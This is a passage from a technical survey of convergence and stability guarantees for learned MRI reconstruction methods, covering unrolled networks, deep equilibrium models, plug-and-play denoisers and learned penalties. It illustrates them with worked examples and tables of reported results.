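| Objective convergence | The successive images approach a minimiser of a stated objective, such as ½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x) | Whether the penalty R suits the patient |
| Stability | As a change in the measurements shrinks to zero, so does the change in the image | How much a realistic amount of noise alters the image |
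| Convergent regularisation | As the noise vanishes and λ adapts to it, the image approaches the one with the lowest penalty among those that fit the noise-free data | Whether that image is the patient's |

Convergent regularisation is the strongest of these guarantees, but even it does not ensure that the null-space part of the image is recovered. In the four-pixel scan, total variation would still fail to recover the image (3, 1, 3, 1), however low the noise.

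An ordinary unrolled network has only stability, and only in the weak sense that it is continuous, because each of its layers is continuous. It may still magnify a small change in its input enormously.

An unrolled network lacks fixed-point convergence because the training loss measures only its last image. Training also has to store the intermediate results of every step, so memory limits the number of steps, typically to 20 or fewer according to Mukherjee and colleagues. If the steps have separate weights, the network can't run for more steps than it was trained with. The end-to-end variational network, for example, has 12 cascades and no weights for a thirteenth.

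An unrolled network also has no objective to minimise. Melnyk and Neumayer point out that using separate parameters for each step amounts to using a different regulariser each time. Sharing the weights across steps would not be enough to create an objective, because an arbitrary U-Net's output is generally not the gradient or the proximal step of any penalty. The network is not a convergent regularisation method either. Training fixes its weights for the noise levels in the training data, it has no parameter that shrinks as the noise does, and the final image may not fit even noise-free measurements.

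Hammernik and colleagues inspected the variational network's intermediate images and found that undersampling artefacts decreased from step to step, but the images did not improve continuously. Instead, the network alternately smoothed and sharpened them. They attribute this to training that optimises only the final image. They say they could have trained the network to improve the image steadily, but this would have made it less flexible.

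### Two learned steps that work, until they don't

A calculation with one unknown, x, shows why good results on training data don't imply convergence. Suppose the objective is ½a(x − x*)², where x* is the true value and the curvature a measures how strongly the scan responds to x. A gradient step of size ν multiplies the error x − x* by 1 − νa.

If the training set contains problems with a = 1 and a = 4, two steps of sizes 1 and 1/4 solve both exactly, because the first step removes the error when a = 1 and the second removes it when a = 4. No training procedure could find a better pair. The table shows how an initial error of 1 changes under these steps and under two steps of a fixed size, 1/6.

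| Curvature a | After learned step 1 | After learned step 2 | After two steps of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 (in training) | −3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 (not in training) | −5 | 2.5 | 0 |

At a = 6, the two learned steps make the error 2.5 times larger. Repeating them would multiply the error by 2.5 each time, so after five rounds it would be almost 100 times its initial size. The fixed step converges for all three curvatures, but slowly. When a = 1, it needs 26 steps to bring the error below 1%.

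Even at a = 4, where the final answer is perfect, the first learned step triples the error. The two learned steps together reduce the error for every curvature between 0 and 5 and increase it above 5. The training examples, at 1 and 4, don't show where that limit lies. In a real scan, the curvatures depend on the sampling pattern, the coils and the scaling of the data, all of which can differ from those in training.

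The case a = 0 corresponds to the null space, where both schemes multiply the error by exactly 1, however many steps they take. An iteration can therefore converge perfectly on what the scanner measured without improving what it didn't measure. Any change to the unmeasured part has to come from the regulariser or the trained network.

### Running a network past its trained depth

Gilton and colleagues tested unrolled networks with more steps than they had in training. They trained networks based on the proximal gradient method on 2,000 knee images from fastMRI, with simulated single-coil scans at 8× acceleration, and then varied the number of steps. Image quality dropped markedly when the number differed from that used in training, and example images showed severe artefacts. The same happened when they used the method to deblur photographs of faces and to reconstruct them from random measurements.

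These networks used the same weights at every step, which makes it possible to keep iterating but doesn't make the iteration converge. Gilton and colleagues' results show that training a network for about five steps and then running it until it converges works poorly. *Starter-Iterator Neural Operator* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, gives the general reason: without suitable constraints, learned parameters need not meet the stability or convergence conditions of the algorithm they came from. The paper acknowledges that its own analysis provides no general guarantee for the nonlinear blocks used in practice.

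Running an unrolled network for extra steps shows that its final image is not the solution to any equation the network was solving. A hospital would never run the extra steps, but they are a useful diagnostic.

### Training the fixed point itself

A deep equilibrium model makes the point at which the iteration settles its output, and training adjusts that point directly. Gilton and colleagues write one version as

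f(x; y) = x + νAᵀ(y − Ax) − νN(x)

Here N is a trained network that replaces the regulariser's gradient. To reconstruct an image, the software searches for an x∞ that satisfies x∞ = f(x∞; y). Training differentiates this equation at the solution instead of backpropagating through every iteration, so the memory needed stays constant even though the model acts like a network with infinitely many layers that share weights.

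Such a point need not exist, and an iteration need not find it. Both are certain if f is a contraction, which means that it brings any two images closer together by at least a fixed factor c < 1:

‖f(x; y) − f(x′; y)‖ ≤ c‖x − x′‖

Let L and μ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of AᵀA, and suppose that N(x) − x changes by at most ε times any change in x. Gilton and colleagues prove that, for a step size below 1/(L + 1), the factor is

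c = 1 − ν(1 + μ − ε)

So the iteration converges if ε is less than 1 + μ. An undersampled single-coil scan has a null space, so μ is zero and the condition becomes ε < 1. With L = 1, ν = 0.4 and ε = 0.9, c is 0.96, and the distance to the fixed point falls below 1% of its initial value after 113 iterations. This takes 21 iterations if ε is 0.5.

The contraction condition also limits instability. If the measurements change, the fixed point moves by at most √L/(1 + μ − ε) times as much, which is 10 times in the first example and twice in the second. The trade-off between accuracy and stability still applies. In the null space, where the data term has no effect, the contraction comes from N alone. The iteration converges to a single image because the trained network determines the part of the image that the measurements do not, and the theorem does not guarantee that this part is correct.

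For deep equilibrium models based on the proximal gradient method or ADMM, a related splitting method, the convergence theorems require μ > 0, a condition that undersampled MRI doesn't meet. Plug-and-play methods have the same problem. Gilton and colleagues report that these deep equilibrium models nevertheless appeared to converge.

Even for the version that the theorem covers, satisfying the condition takes care. Every layer of the trained network was normalised, as is usual, so that it could not magnify a difference between inputs. In a network whose layers compute a correction to the input, this guarantees only ε ≤ 1, but undersampled MRI needs ε < 1.

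Accuracy was good but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The measure was peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score on which one extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error.

| Base algorithm | Unrolled, 4× | Equilibrium, 4× | Unrolled, 8× | Equilibrium, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 32.44 | 33.41 | 31.13 | 32.01 |
| Proximal gradient | 32.49 | 33.66 | 30.97 | 31.02 |
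| ADMM | 32.56 | 33.72 | 31.82 | 31.38 |

At 4×, the equilibrium models gained about one decibel over the unrolled networks. At 8×, the proximal gradient version gained almost nothing and the ADMM version did worse than its unrolled counterpart. The equilibrium models were also slower. With the proximal gradient method at 4×, they took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the unrolled network. These results used an acceleration technique that combines several earlier iterates. With plain iteration, the equilibrium model scored 31.86 dB, below the unrolled network.

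Later work has mostly tried to make these models easier to train. In *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems*, Mehta, Kitichotkul and colleagues (2025) trained them without reference images, using the fact that a shifted or rotated image is still a plausible image. Their tests included noisy MRI at 8× acceleration. Differentiating the fixed-point equation exactly gave better results than a popular shortcut that skips part of the calculation. *i-DEQ* (2026) adds inertia, so each update carries over part of the previous one.

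A fixed point still isn't defined as the minimizer of a stated objective. In *LAMA-Net*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this makes it hard to explain in what sense the image is optimal. They add that convergence can be slow when the contraction factor is close to 1, and that training can be slow and unstable. Designers can obtain an objective by further constraining the layers so that the trained block is the proximal step of some convex penalty. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Parseval proximal networks as an example. This constraint limits the functions that the network can represent.

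### What the recent convergence proofs assume

LAMA-Net keeps learned steps but checks each one. Ding and colleagues designed it for computed tomography (CT), where it reconstructs an image and a full set of measurements together. Its explicit objective includes two learned penalties, one for the image and one for the measurements, which stay the same at every iteration. The network proposes an update, and the algorithm accepts it only if the objective falls by enough relative to the size of the change. A second test rejects updates that are too small relative to the objective's current slope. If either test fails, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step instead and shortens it until the objective falls.

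In the one-variable example with a = 6, this check would reject the first learned step, which would raise the objective from 3 to 75. The second learned step would then start from the original point and halve the error, without any retraining. Without the check, the two steps together would increase the error 2.5-fold.

The learned penalties have sharp corners, so the algorithm works with a smoothed version and gradually reduces the smoothing. Ding and colleagues prove that a specified subsequence of the images can accumulate only at Clarke stationary points, where a generalised form of the slope is zero. Such a point may not be a minimiser, and the result does not rule out the images moving between several such points indefinitely. The result also applies to an algorithm that runs forever, while LAMA-Net usually runs for only several steps.

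*Restarted contractive operators to learn at equilibrium* (2025) treats K unrolled iterations as one block, which it repeats, and applies the condition to the whole block. If the block is a contraction, repeating it converges at a steady rate, even if a single step within it increases the error. The two learned steps above form such a block for curvatures between 0 and 5. At a = 2, for example, each repetition halves the error. At a = 6, where the example fails, the block is not a contraction and the guarantee does not apply. The difficulty is establishing that a large trained network meets the condition for every scan it will process.

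For learned ISTA, the theory goes further and bounds the distance to the true image. In their 2026 notes, Melnyk and Neumayer show that if the network is to recover every sufficiently sparse x, its two matrices must eventually satisfy W₂ = I − W₁A. The matrices therefore cannot be learned independently, and the step must again resemble a data-consistency step. With this coupling, there are weights for which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor proportional to the noise. The weights can differ between steps.

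The theorem requires (2s − 1)μ(A) < 1, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients and μ(A), the generalised mutual coherence, measures how easily one coefficient can be mistaken for another in the scan data. A single-coil image of 256 × 256 pixels at 4× has four times as many unknowns as measurements, so μ(A) is at least about 0.0068. The theorem then covers at most 74 nonzero coefficients out of 65,536, far fewer than an image of a knee or brain needs. The proof also sets the thresholds from the worst error over all possible images, which nobody can compute. It shows that good weights exist, but not that training will find them.

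None of these results applies to the end-to-end variational network as Sriram and colleagues built it. The network has no objective that a check could use, its cascades differ from one another, and nothing limits how much its U-Nets magnify a difference between two inputs.

### Does a fixed-depth network need to converge?

A defender of unrolled networks can answer that asking whether they converge is misplaced, because a network with 12 cascades is a defined function that always gives the same image for the same measurements, and no user decides when to stop. Mukherjee and colleagues describe unrolling as merely a way to choose a network's architecture. On this view, an unrolled network should be compared with a statistical estimator. *Learned reconstruction methods for inverse problems* (Ratti, 2023) develops this comparison in general form. A classical method solves a new problem for each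 patient, while a learned method approximates, once for all patients, the map from measurements to images that does best on average.

Stopping early can also help when an algorithm fits noisy data without a penalty, because later iterations increasingly fit the noise. Hammernik and colleagues present their variational network as a descendant of methods that stop early for this reason. On ten patients outside the training set, the network had a lower average squared error than compressed sensing for every sequence and acceleration they tested, even though the compressed-sensing method solves a convex problem, for which convergence theory exists. For one standard knee sequence at 4×, the error was 1.65 for the network and 2.38 for compressed sensing.

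This is a good argument against treating convergence as a requirement, but the guarantees that replace it also need evidence. The network approximates the best estimator only if it has enough training data and a flexible enough design, and "best" means best for the population in the training set. With a squared-error loss, a rare lesion can therefore lose most of its contrast, as in the earlier example of ten patients. Ratti notes that the stability and convergence expected of a classical regulariser are not straightforward to verify for learned methods.

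Convergence also has a practical use that the defence leaves out. If an iterative method is proven to converge, its software can report how much the last iteration changed each patient's image, and a large change is a warning that something is wrong. In the example with a = 6, the fixed-depth network returns its answer after two steps, as it does for the training problems, even though that answer is 2.5 times further from fitting the data than the starting value was. Software for a fixed-depth network can give a similar warning by reporting the mismatch between the final image and the measurements. Neither check would detect an error in the null space, because the mismatch would stay at zero, and so would the change per iteration once a method had converged.

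## Using a trained denoiser inside an iterative algorithm: when it converges

An unrolled network stops after a fixed number of steps, but a plug-and-play method keeps iterating until the image stops changing. Whether that ever happens depends on the denoiser. In its simplest form, one iteration is

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ − νAᴴ(Axₖ − y))

The expression in brackets is the usual gradient step towards fitting the data, and the trained denoiser D replaces the proximal step. Training D requires only clean images with synthetic noise added, so it needs no raw k-space data. Tan, Mukherjee and Tang (2025) stress in *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* that one denoiser can serve many forward operators. Many groups use ADMM instead of the proximal gradient method. It alternates between denoising and a least-squares fit to the data, and keeps a running total of the difference between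 their results.

### Why the classical proof fails

The classical convergence proof works because the data step and the proximal step both help minimise the same objective. A network trained to remove noise is generally not the proximal step of any penalty, so the proof usually does not apply.

A smooth denoiser can be the proximal step of a penalty only if its Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel, is symmetric. For example, the two-pixel denoiser D(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂) has an asymmetric Jacobian, because raising x₁ by 1 raises the second output by ½, but raising x₂ leaves the first output unchanged. This denoiser is therefore not the proximal step of any penalty.

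Regularisation by denoising (RED) tries to supply an explicit penalty, R(x) = ½⟨x, x − D(x)⟩, which is small when the denoiser removes little from x. It treats x − D(x) as the gradient of R. For the two-pixel denoiser at the image (1, 3), x − D(x) is (0, 1), but the true gradient of R is (−0.75, 1.25), so an algorithm that uses x − D(x) is not doing gradient descent on R. Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2021), in *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play*, note that existing deep denoisers lack the symmetry RED requires, so RED with them minimises no explicit objective and may not converge.

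Undersampled MRI is a hard case because only the denoiser acts on the null-space part of the image. If the denoiser strengthens a null-space pattern by 5% per pass, as a network that sharpens edges might, the pattern becomes about 11 times as strong after 50 iterations without worsening the fit to the measurements.

### Limiting what the denoiser removes

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, did without a penalty and looked for conditions that make the whole iteration a contraction. Their condition concerns the residual x − D(x), the part that the denoiser removes:

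‖(x − D(x)) − (x′ − D(x′))‖ ≤ ε‖x − x′‖

With L and μ again the largest and smallest eigenvalues of AᴴA, Ryu and colleagues prove that one iteration multiplies the distance between any two images by at most

c = max(|1 − νμ|, |1 − νL|) × (1 + ε)

The best step size, 2/(L + μ), reduces the first factor to (L − μ)/(L + μ), so c can be below 1 only if

ε < 2μ/(L − μ)

For L = 1 and μ = 0.1, the limit on ε is about 0.22. With ε = 0.1, the contraction factor c is 0.9, so the distance to the fixed point falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 iterations.

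Limiting ε to 0.22 permits only a weak denoiser. A perfect denoiser would return the same clean image from two noisy copies of it. The parts it removed would then differ by as much as the copies do, so ε would be at least 1. With ε = 0.22, at least 78% of the difference between the copies remains after each pass.

The theorem also requires μ > 0, which makes the data term strongly convex. In an undersampled single-coil scan μ is 0, so c is at least 1 + ε for every step size and the theorem does not apply. Ryu and colleagues note that this requirement excludes compressed sensing. Extra coils can make μ positive but still too small to help much. For the four-pixel scan with overlapping coils, μ is about 0.0007 times L, so ε would have to stay below 0.0014. Their ADMM theorem allows any ε below 1, but it also requires μ > 0, and the smallest permitted value of its step-size parameter grows without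 limit as μ approaches zero.

Even a loose limit on ε must be enforced carefully. A common way to stop each layer from magnifying differences is to reshape its filters into a matrix and normalise the matrix. When Ryu and colleagues trained a four-layer network this way, its layers still magnified differences by up to 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, which allows a factor of 33 overall. They therefore normalised the convolution itself, which lengthened the training of a 17-layer denoiser from about 4 hours to 5.

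### Denoisers that never push images apart

Another condition does cover μ = 0. A denoiser is firmly nonexpansive if

‖D(x) − D(x′)‖² + ‖(x − D(x)) − (x′ − D(x′))‖² ≤ ‖x − x′‖²

The iteration then converges for any step size below 2/L if it has a fixed point, according to a classical theorem that Tan and colleagues review. The iteration may have several fixed points, and the starting image can determine which one it reaches.

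This property is hard to establish for a real network. Pritchard and Parhi (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers*, point out that computing the Lipschitz constant of even a two-layer network is NP-hard, and that the usual normalisation procedures reach their target only in the limit, so the guarantee becomes a heuristic if they are stopped early. According to *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction* (2026), a global constraint can significantly degrade strong denoisers, so some groups only penalise violations on their training samples. That improves the images but does not prove that the property holds for a new patient's scan. The paper proposes denoisers that are nonexpansive by construction, and *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) proposes contractive ones.

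A denoiser that is a contraction cannot be ideal. An ideal denoiser leaves every clean image unchanged, so the distance between two clean knee images stays the same. A contraction reduces the distance between any two different images, so it can leave at most one image unchanged.

### Gradient-step denoisers

Hurault and colleagues kept the objective and changed the form of the denoiser. Theirs is one gradient step on an explicit penalty g:

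D(x) = x − ∇g(x), with g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖²

N is an ordinary image-to-image network, and g is zero for any image that N leaves unchanged. Automatic differentiation computes ∇g. Training adjusts N until D removes noise well. The Jacobian of D is symmetric by construction.

The algorithm takes a step of size τλ along −∇g and then a proximal step on the data term, which pulls the image towards the measurements. It minimises

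F(x) = ½‖Ax − y‖² + λg(x)

Suppose that when x changes, ∇g changes by at most L_g times as much. Hurault and colleagues prove that if τ is below 1/(λL_g), F never increases, the change in the image per iteration goes to zero, and every limit point of the images is a stationary point of F. If the images also stay bounded and F satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, they converge to a single stationary point. The theorem does not require μ > 0, so it covers undersampled MRI.

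The user does not need to know L_g beforehand, because the software computes F after each trial step and shrinks τ by a tenth until F falls enough. In the experiments, L_g was slightly above 1 for most images, and the software rarely had to shrink τ.

In tests on photographs, not MR images, the constraint had little effect on image quality. For deblurring at three noise levels, the method averaged 32.33, 28.90 and 27.44 dB, compared with 32.50, 28.91 and 27.42 dB for DPIR, a leading plug-and-play method without a convergence guarantee. DPIR normally runs for only eight iterations, and Hurault and colleagues show that it can diverge if run for longer. A method with a Lipschitz-constrained denoiser reached 31.44 dB at the lowest noise level, about 1 dB below DPIR.

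*From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues, 2025) analyses denoisers that are closer to the classical scheme because they are trained to be exactly a gradient step or a proximal step of an explicit function. With a proximal denoiser, the ordinary plug-and-play iteration converges only under restrictive parameter settings. *A relaxed proximal gradient descent algorithm for convergent plug-and-play with proximal denoiser* (2023) modifies the iteration to loosen these restrictions.

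Because g need not be convex, F can have several minima. In the single-coil four-pixel scan, every image (3 + t, 1, 3 − t, 1) fits the data (8, 4). Suppose N leaves both (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and the penalty peaks halfway between them, at t = 1. Filling the missing k-space samples with zeros gives (3, 1, 3, 1), and an algorithm that starts there stays there. If it starts at t = 1.5 instead, it moves to (5, 1, 1, 1). Both runs are consistent with the theorem and end with F at zero.

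### Learned proximal networks

Pritchard and Parhi secure the proximal property through the architecture alone, building on learned proximal networks that other researchers introduced. Such a network starts from a function Ψ that is convex whatever its weights are. Its hidden layers combine earlier results with non-negative weights only, its activation functions are convex and never decrease, and a term ½α‖x‖² with α between 0 and 1 completes it. The denoiser is the gradient of Ψ. The gradient of a convex function is always the proximal step of some penalty, here

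φ(x) = Ψ*(x) − ½‖x‖²

where Ψ* is the convex conjugate of Ψ, the largest value of ⟨x, z⟩ − Ψ(z) over all images z. The penalty itself need not be convex. For a step size ν below 1/L, the classical argument applies again: the objective ½ν‖Ax − y‖² + φ(x) never rises, and under the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which standard activation functions satisfy, the images converge to a critical point.

The proof does not depend on training, so the iteration converges even with a badly trained network. If all the learned weights are zero and α is 0.8, the denoiser multiplies every pixel by 0.8, which is the proximal step of 0.125‖x‖². For the data (8, 4) and a step size just under the limit, the iteration then converges to about (2.4, 0.8, 2.4, 0.8) for either of the two patients.

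The convergence guarantee holds only if the implementation matches the theorem. An earlier application to large CT images ran a network on overlapping 128 × 128 windows and averaged the results. Pritchard and Parhi note that this averaged output is not a proximal step, so the guarantee no longer applies. They instead trained networks on whole images, including 320 × 320 fastMRI knees, and reconstructed simulated 15-coil scans at 2× and 4× acceleration. The learned penalty could be too strong, and one remedy was to average the denoiser's output with its input, which keeps the network in the same class. Convex networks of this type are also known to represent only a limited range of functions.

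### Constrained and unconstrained denoisers on MRI data

Ryu and colleagues compared denoisers with and without their constraint on simulated MRI data, using 30% of k-space (an acceleration of about 3.3×) and added noise. They trained the denoisers only on photographs. DnCNN has 17 layers and SimpleCNN has four. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels for a brain image.

| Algorithm and sampling | DnCNN | DnCNN, constrained | SimpleCNN | SimpleCNN, constrained |
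|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal gradient, random | 19.59 | 19.82 | 15.58 | 17.65 |
| Proximal gradient, Cartesian | 14.76 | 14.82 | 12.78 | 13.02 |
| ADMM, random | 19.86 | 19.91 | 16.68 | 17.77 |
| ADMM, Cartesian | 14.86 | 15.11 | 13.03 | 12.73 |

Total variation scored 16.92 dB with random sampling and 12.77 dB with Cartesian sampling. Including a second image and radial sampling, each network had 12 comparisons with and without the constraint. The constraint improved DnCNN's score in all 12, by 0.02 to 0.25 dB, and SimpleCNN's in 11, by up to 2.8 dB.

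So the constraint did not reduce accuracy here, although it did in the deblurring experiment. But this experiment is weak evidence for choosing between methods today. It used two images, its scores are low by current standards, and the convergence theorem did not cover it because 70% of k-space was missing.

### Convergence to the right image

Ryu and colleagues state that their theory does not address how well the method recovers the image. Pritchard and Parhi found in their CT tests that image quality eventually fell as the iterations continued, although they did not see this in MRI.

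To find the most probable image given the data, the algorithm needs the proximal step of −log p, where p is the probability density of real images. Pesme, Meanti and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAP Estimation with Denoisers* that a gradient-step denoiser's penalty is explicit but is not −log p. They show how to compute the correct proximal step with an ideal denoiser, meaning one with the smallest possible mean squared error, by repeatedly averaging its output with the original input while lowering the noise level it assumes. After k rounds the error is at most proportional to (ln k + 7)/(k + 1). The proof assumes that log p is concave, so p cannot have two separate peaks. This assumption, which Pesme and colleagues call idealised, may well fail for a population in which most knees are intact and some have a distinct tear.

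Wolf, Fadili and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Matters in PnP*, bound the distance to the patient's true image directly. They study

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ + γB(y − Axₖ))

where B is a matrix that the designer chooses, often Aᴴ, and D is the ideal denoiser for a finite set of training images. Their bound combines a starting error that shrinks by a factor q per iteration with three errors that remain: one from measurement noise, one from the denoiser's finite training set, and one proportional to the distance between the patient's image and the nearest training image. The shrinkage factor is

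q = L_D √(1 − 1/κ²)

L_D bounds how much the denoiser can magnify a difference. The condition number κ compares the strongest response of BA to any image change with its weakest response to a change from the patient's image towards another plausible image or a mixture of plausible images. The theorem requires q < 1, so κ must be below 2.4 when L_D is 1.1 and below about 1.15 when L_D is 2.

These conditions are hard to meet in accelerated MRI. One is that no change towards a plausible image lies in the null space of BA. The single-coil four-pixel scan breaks this condition, because (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) give the same data. With the overlapping coils and B = Aᴴ, κ is about 40 even if those two images and their mixtures are the only plausible ones, and the denoiser must not magnify differences by more than 0.03%. For the ideal denoiser, the proof uses L_D = M²/σ², where M is the largest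 norm of a plausible image and σ is the noise level per pixel the denoiser was designed for. A 256 × 256 image with pixel values near 1 has a norm of about 256, so L_D falls to 1 only when σ reaches about 256, and noise that strong would hide the image. Wolf and colleagues also give a version for trained networks that uses the network's own Lipschitz constant, which could be far smaller but is NP-hard to compute exactly.

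For designers, the most useful result from Wolf and colleagues is a second bound, averaged over patients, that grows with the mismatch between the denoiser's training noise and the measurement noise. Developers usually train a denoiser on noise that is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, but in a single-coil scan the measurement noise enters only at the k-space positions that the scanner sampled. Wolf and colleagues conclude that nobody should choose the denoiser independently of the scan, which weakens the case for using one denoiser with every sampling pattern. However, matching the noise exactly conflicts with another assumption of the theorem, that the training noise can reproduce every plausible image. With B = Aᴴ and perfectly matched noise, this assumption would mean that plausible images have no content in the unsampled part of k-space, which is untrue of real anatomy.

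The error bound's term for the nearest training image matters most for unusual patients. At low noise, the ideal denoiser behaves like a search for the closest training example, which Wolf and colleagues call memorisation. If no training image contains a lesion like the patient's, the bound allows an error at least as large as the lesion.

### Checking a particular system

An assessor who can run the denoiser and save the intermediate images can test most of the convergence conditions. They can estimate ε by running pairs of images through the denoiser and dividing the difference between what it removed from each image by the difference between the inputs. Ryu and colleagues did this with the images from successive iterations and the final image, and plotted the ratios in a histogram. The largest ratio is a lower bound on ε, so it can only disprove a claimed upper limit. BM3D, a widely used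 classical denoiser, failed this test because its largest ratio exceeded 1. The pairs should come from actual runs on the hospital's own protocols, because convergence depends on how the denoiser treats the images the algorithm produces.

The symmetry of the denoiser's Jacobian J is also easy to test. For two random images u and v, uᵀJv and vᵀJu should agree up to rounding error. If they differ, the denoiser is not the gradient of any function, and a vendor's claim that the software minimises an objective needs another justification.

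Plotting the change per iteration shows whether a run is settling, provided the run continues well past the number of iterations used in the clinic. However, a run can drift forever even as the change shrinks. In an example from Pritchard and Parhi, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in one direction never settle, although the thousandth step is only 0.001 long. For a gradient-step denoiser, the assessor can also plot the objective. Any rise beyond rounding error means the step size is too large or the software does not implement the method in the proof.

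The last test is to vary the starting image. If the iteration is a contraction, every start must lead to the same result, so two different results prove that it isn't one. For methods with a non-convex penalty, different results are acceptable and show where the data don't determine the image. The starts should include images with and without the lesion, since small random changes to the usual start may all lead to the same local minimum.

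## Learning the penalty function itself: what a guarantee buys and what it leaves open

Training a gradient-step denoiser to remove noise produces a penalty as a by-product. Other methods fit the penalty R directly to example images, then use a standard algorithm to minimise the classical objective, ½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x). Anyone with R can evaluate it on any image, but its form limits how accurate the reconstruction can be.

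### Penalties trained to recognise artefacts

Network Tikhonov, or NETT, trains a network Ψ to pick out the artefacts in an image and uses their size as the penalty, R(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖². The training set contains clean images x and degraded versions z, such as the folded images from undersampled scans. Training minimises the average of

‖Ψ(z) − (z − x)‖² + ‖Ψ(x)‖²

This is small if Ψ outputs exactly the artefacts of a degraded image and zero for a clean one. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, under mild conditions on the network, NETT is a convergent regularisation, which is the strongest of their four guarantees.

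Training Ψ involves no reconstruction, so lowering the loss may not improve the image. Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, compared many learned penalties in one software framework. With NETT, the training and validation losses kept falling while the reconstructions often got worse.

*Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems* (2018) trains R itself to tell clean images from degraded ones. In the form that Hertrich and colleagues use, training minimises

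average R(x) − average R(z) + γ · average of max(‖∇R‖ − 1, 0)²

The clean and degraded images can come from different patients, which makes training data easier to find. The last term, with weight γ, penalizes slopes of R above 1. Without it, training could widen the gap between the two averages indefinitely by scaling R up.

In theory, the best such R is the distance to the nearest real image, provided that moving every degraded image to its nearest real one would reproduce the true mix of patients. The four-pixel single-coil scan doesn't meet this condition, because filling the missing samples with zeros turns both (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) into (3, 1, 3, 1). That is already a real image, so both would stay there, and the rarer patients, those with (5, 1, 1, 1), would disappear from the mix.

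The stability guarantee is also weak. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example with a single unknown, whose true value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and degraded values distributed uniformly between −½ and ½. The best penalty is then −|x|. With λ = 1, a measurement of 0.01 is reconstructed as 1.01, and a measurement of −0.01 as −1.01. This jump is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some subsequence of the reconstructions converges as the measurements approach a limit.

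### Convex penalties

A convex penalty rules out such jumps if it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. One way to build a convex R is an input-convex network, the same kind of network that supplies the function Ψ in learned proximal networks. The adversarial convex regulariser trains one with the loss above. Suppose that R is ρ-strongly convex, meaning that R(x) − (ρ/2)‖x‖² is still convex. The objective then has exactly one minimiser. If the measurements change by δ, the image changes by at most

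βδ / (λρ)

where β is the largest factor by which A can stretch an image. With β = ρ = 1 and λ = 0.01, a change of 0.001 in the data moves the image by at most 0.1.

The method is also a convergent regularisation if λ and δ/λ both go to zero as the noise level δ does. Setting λ = √δ meets both conditions. With β = ρ = 1, the bound for a noise level of 0.0001 is then 0.01.

A much simpler design works at least as well in practice. Goujon, Neumayer and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural-Network-Based Convex Regularizer for Inverse Problems*, use a sum of one-dimensional convex functions,

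R(x) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(wᵢᵀx)

Each wᵢ is a filter at one position in the image, and each profile ψᵢ sets the penalty for that filter's response. Total variation has this form, with differences between neighbouring pixels as the filters and the absolute value as the profile. Here, both the filters and the profiles are learned by running a few gradient steps of a denoising problem on small image patches and adjusting R to bring the result close to the clean patch. Training takes minutes. Many of the learned profiles were smoothed versions of the absolute value.

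For this convex ridge regulariser, Goujon and colleagues prove that a minimiser exists if every profile has a minimum. They also prove that the reconstructions x₁ and x₂ from measurements y₁ and y₂ satisfy

‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖

This bound applies only to the part of the image that the scanner measured. The images (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) have the same single-coil data, so a jump from one to the other would not violate the bound. The theorem also does not guarantee a unique minimiser.

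Convexity also restricts what a penalty can express. A convex R is never higher at the midpoint of two images than the average of its values at those images. The blurred image (4, 1, 2, 1) is the midpoint of (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1), so it cannot have a higher penalty than both, although no patient looks like it. A convex penalty therefore cannot encode the fact that a cartilage is either intact or torn and never halfway between.

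### Weakly convex penalties

Goujon, Neumayer and Unser (2023) relax the convexity requirement on the penalty by a controlled amount in *Learning Weakly Convex Regularizers for Convergent Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*. A penalty is ρ-weakly convex if adding (ρ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex. In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged and the data term ½‖x − y‖² has curvature 1 in every direction, so the whole objective is convex if ρ ≤ 1. Their weakly convex ridge regulariser meets this condition by normalising the filters and keeping the curvature of every profile at −1 or above.

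Training compares the exact minimiser of the denoising problem with the clean image at many noise levels and sums the absolute errors. The learned penalty rises and then levels off, so a strong edge is penalised only slightly more than a moderate one and keeps its contrast. Wavelet sparsity, by comparison, reduced a coefficient of 3.0 to 2.5. On a standard set of photographs, changing the penalty from convex to weakly convex raised the denoising score by 0.58 to 0.72 dB, depending on the noise level.

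Part of this guarantee fails for undersampled MRI. In the null space, the data term has no curvature to offset the negative curvature of R, so the objective can have several minima. The proof then shows only that the algorithm reaches a critical point, where the slope is zero. *Weakly Convex Regularisers for Inverse Problems* (Shumaylov, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by redefining convergent regularisation in terms of critical points and proving that a class of weakly convex penalties meets this definition.

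The full guarantee is available for MR images that need only denoising. *Weakly-Convex Regularization for Magnetic Resonance Image Denoising* (2025) reports fewer artefacts than with leading deep-learning denoisers, and checks this by tracing nerve fibres in diffusion scans.

### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

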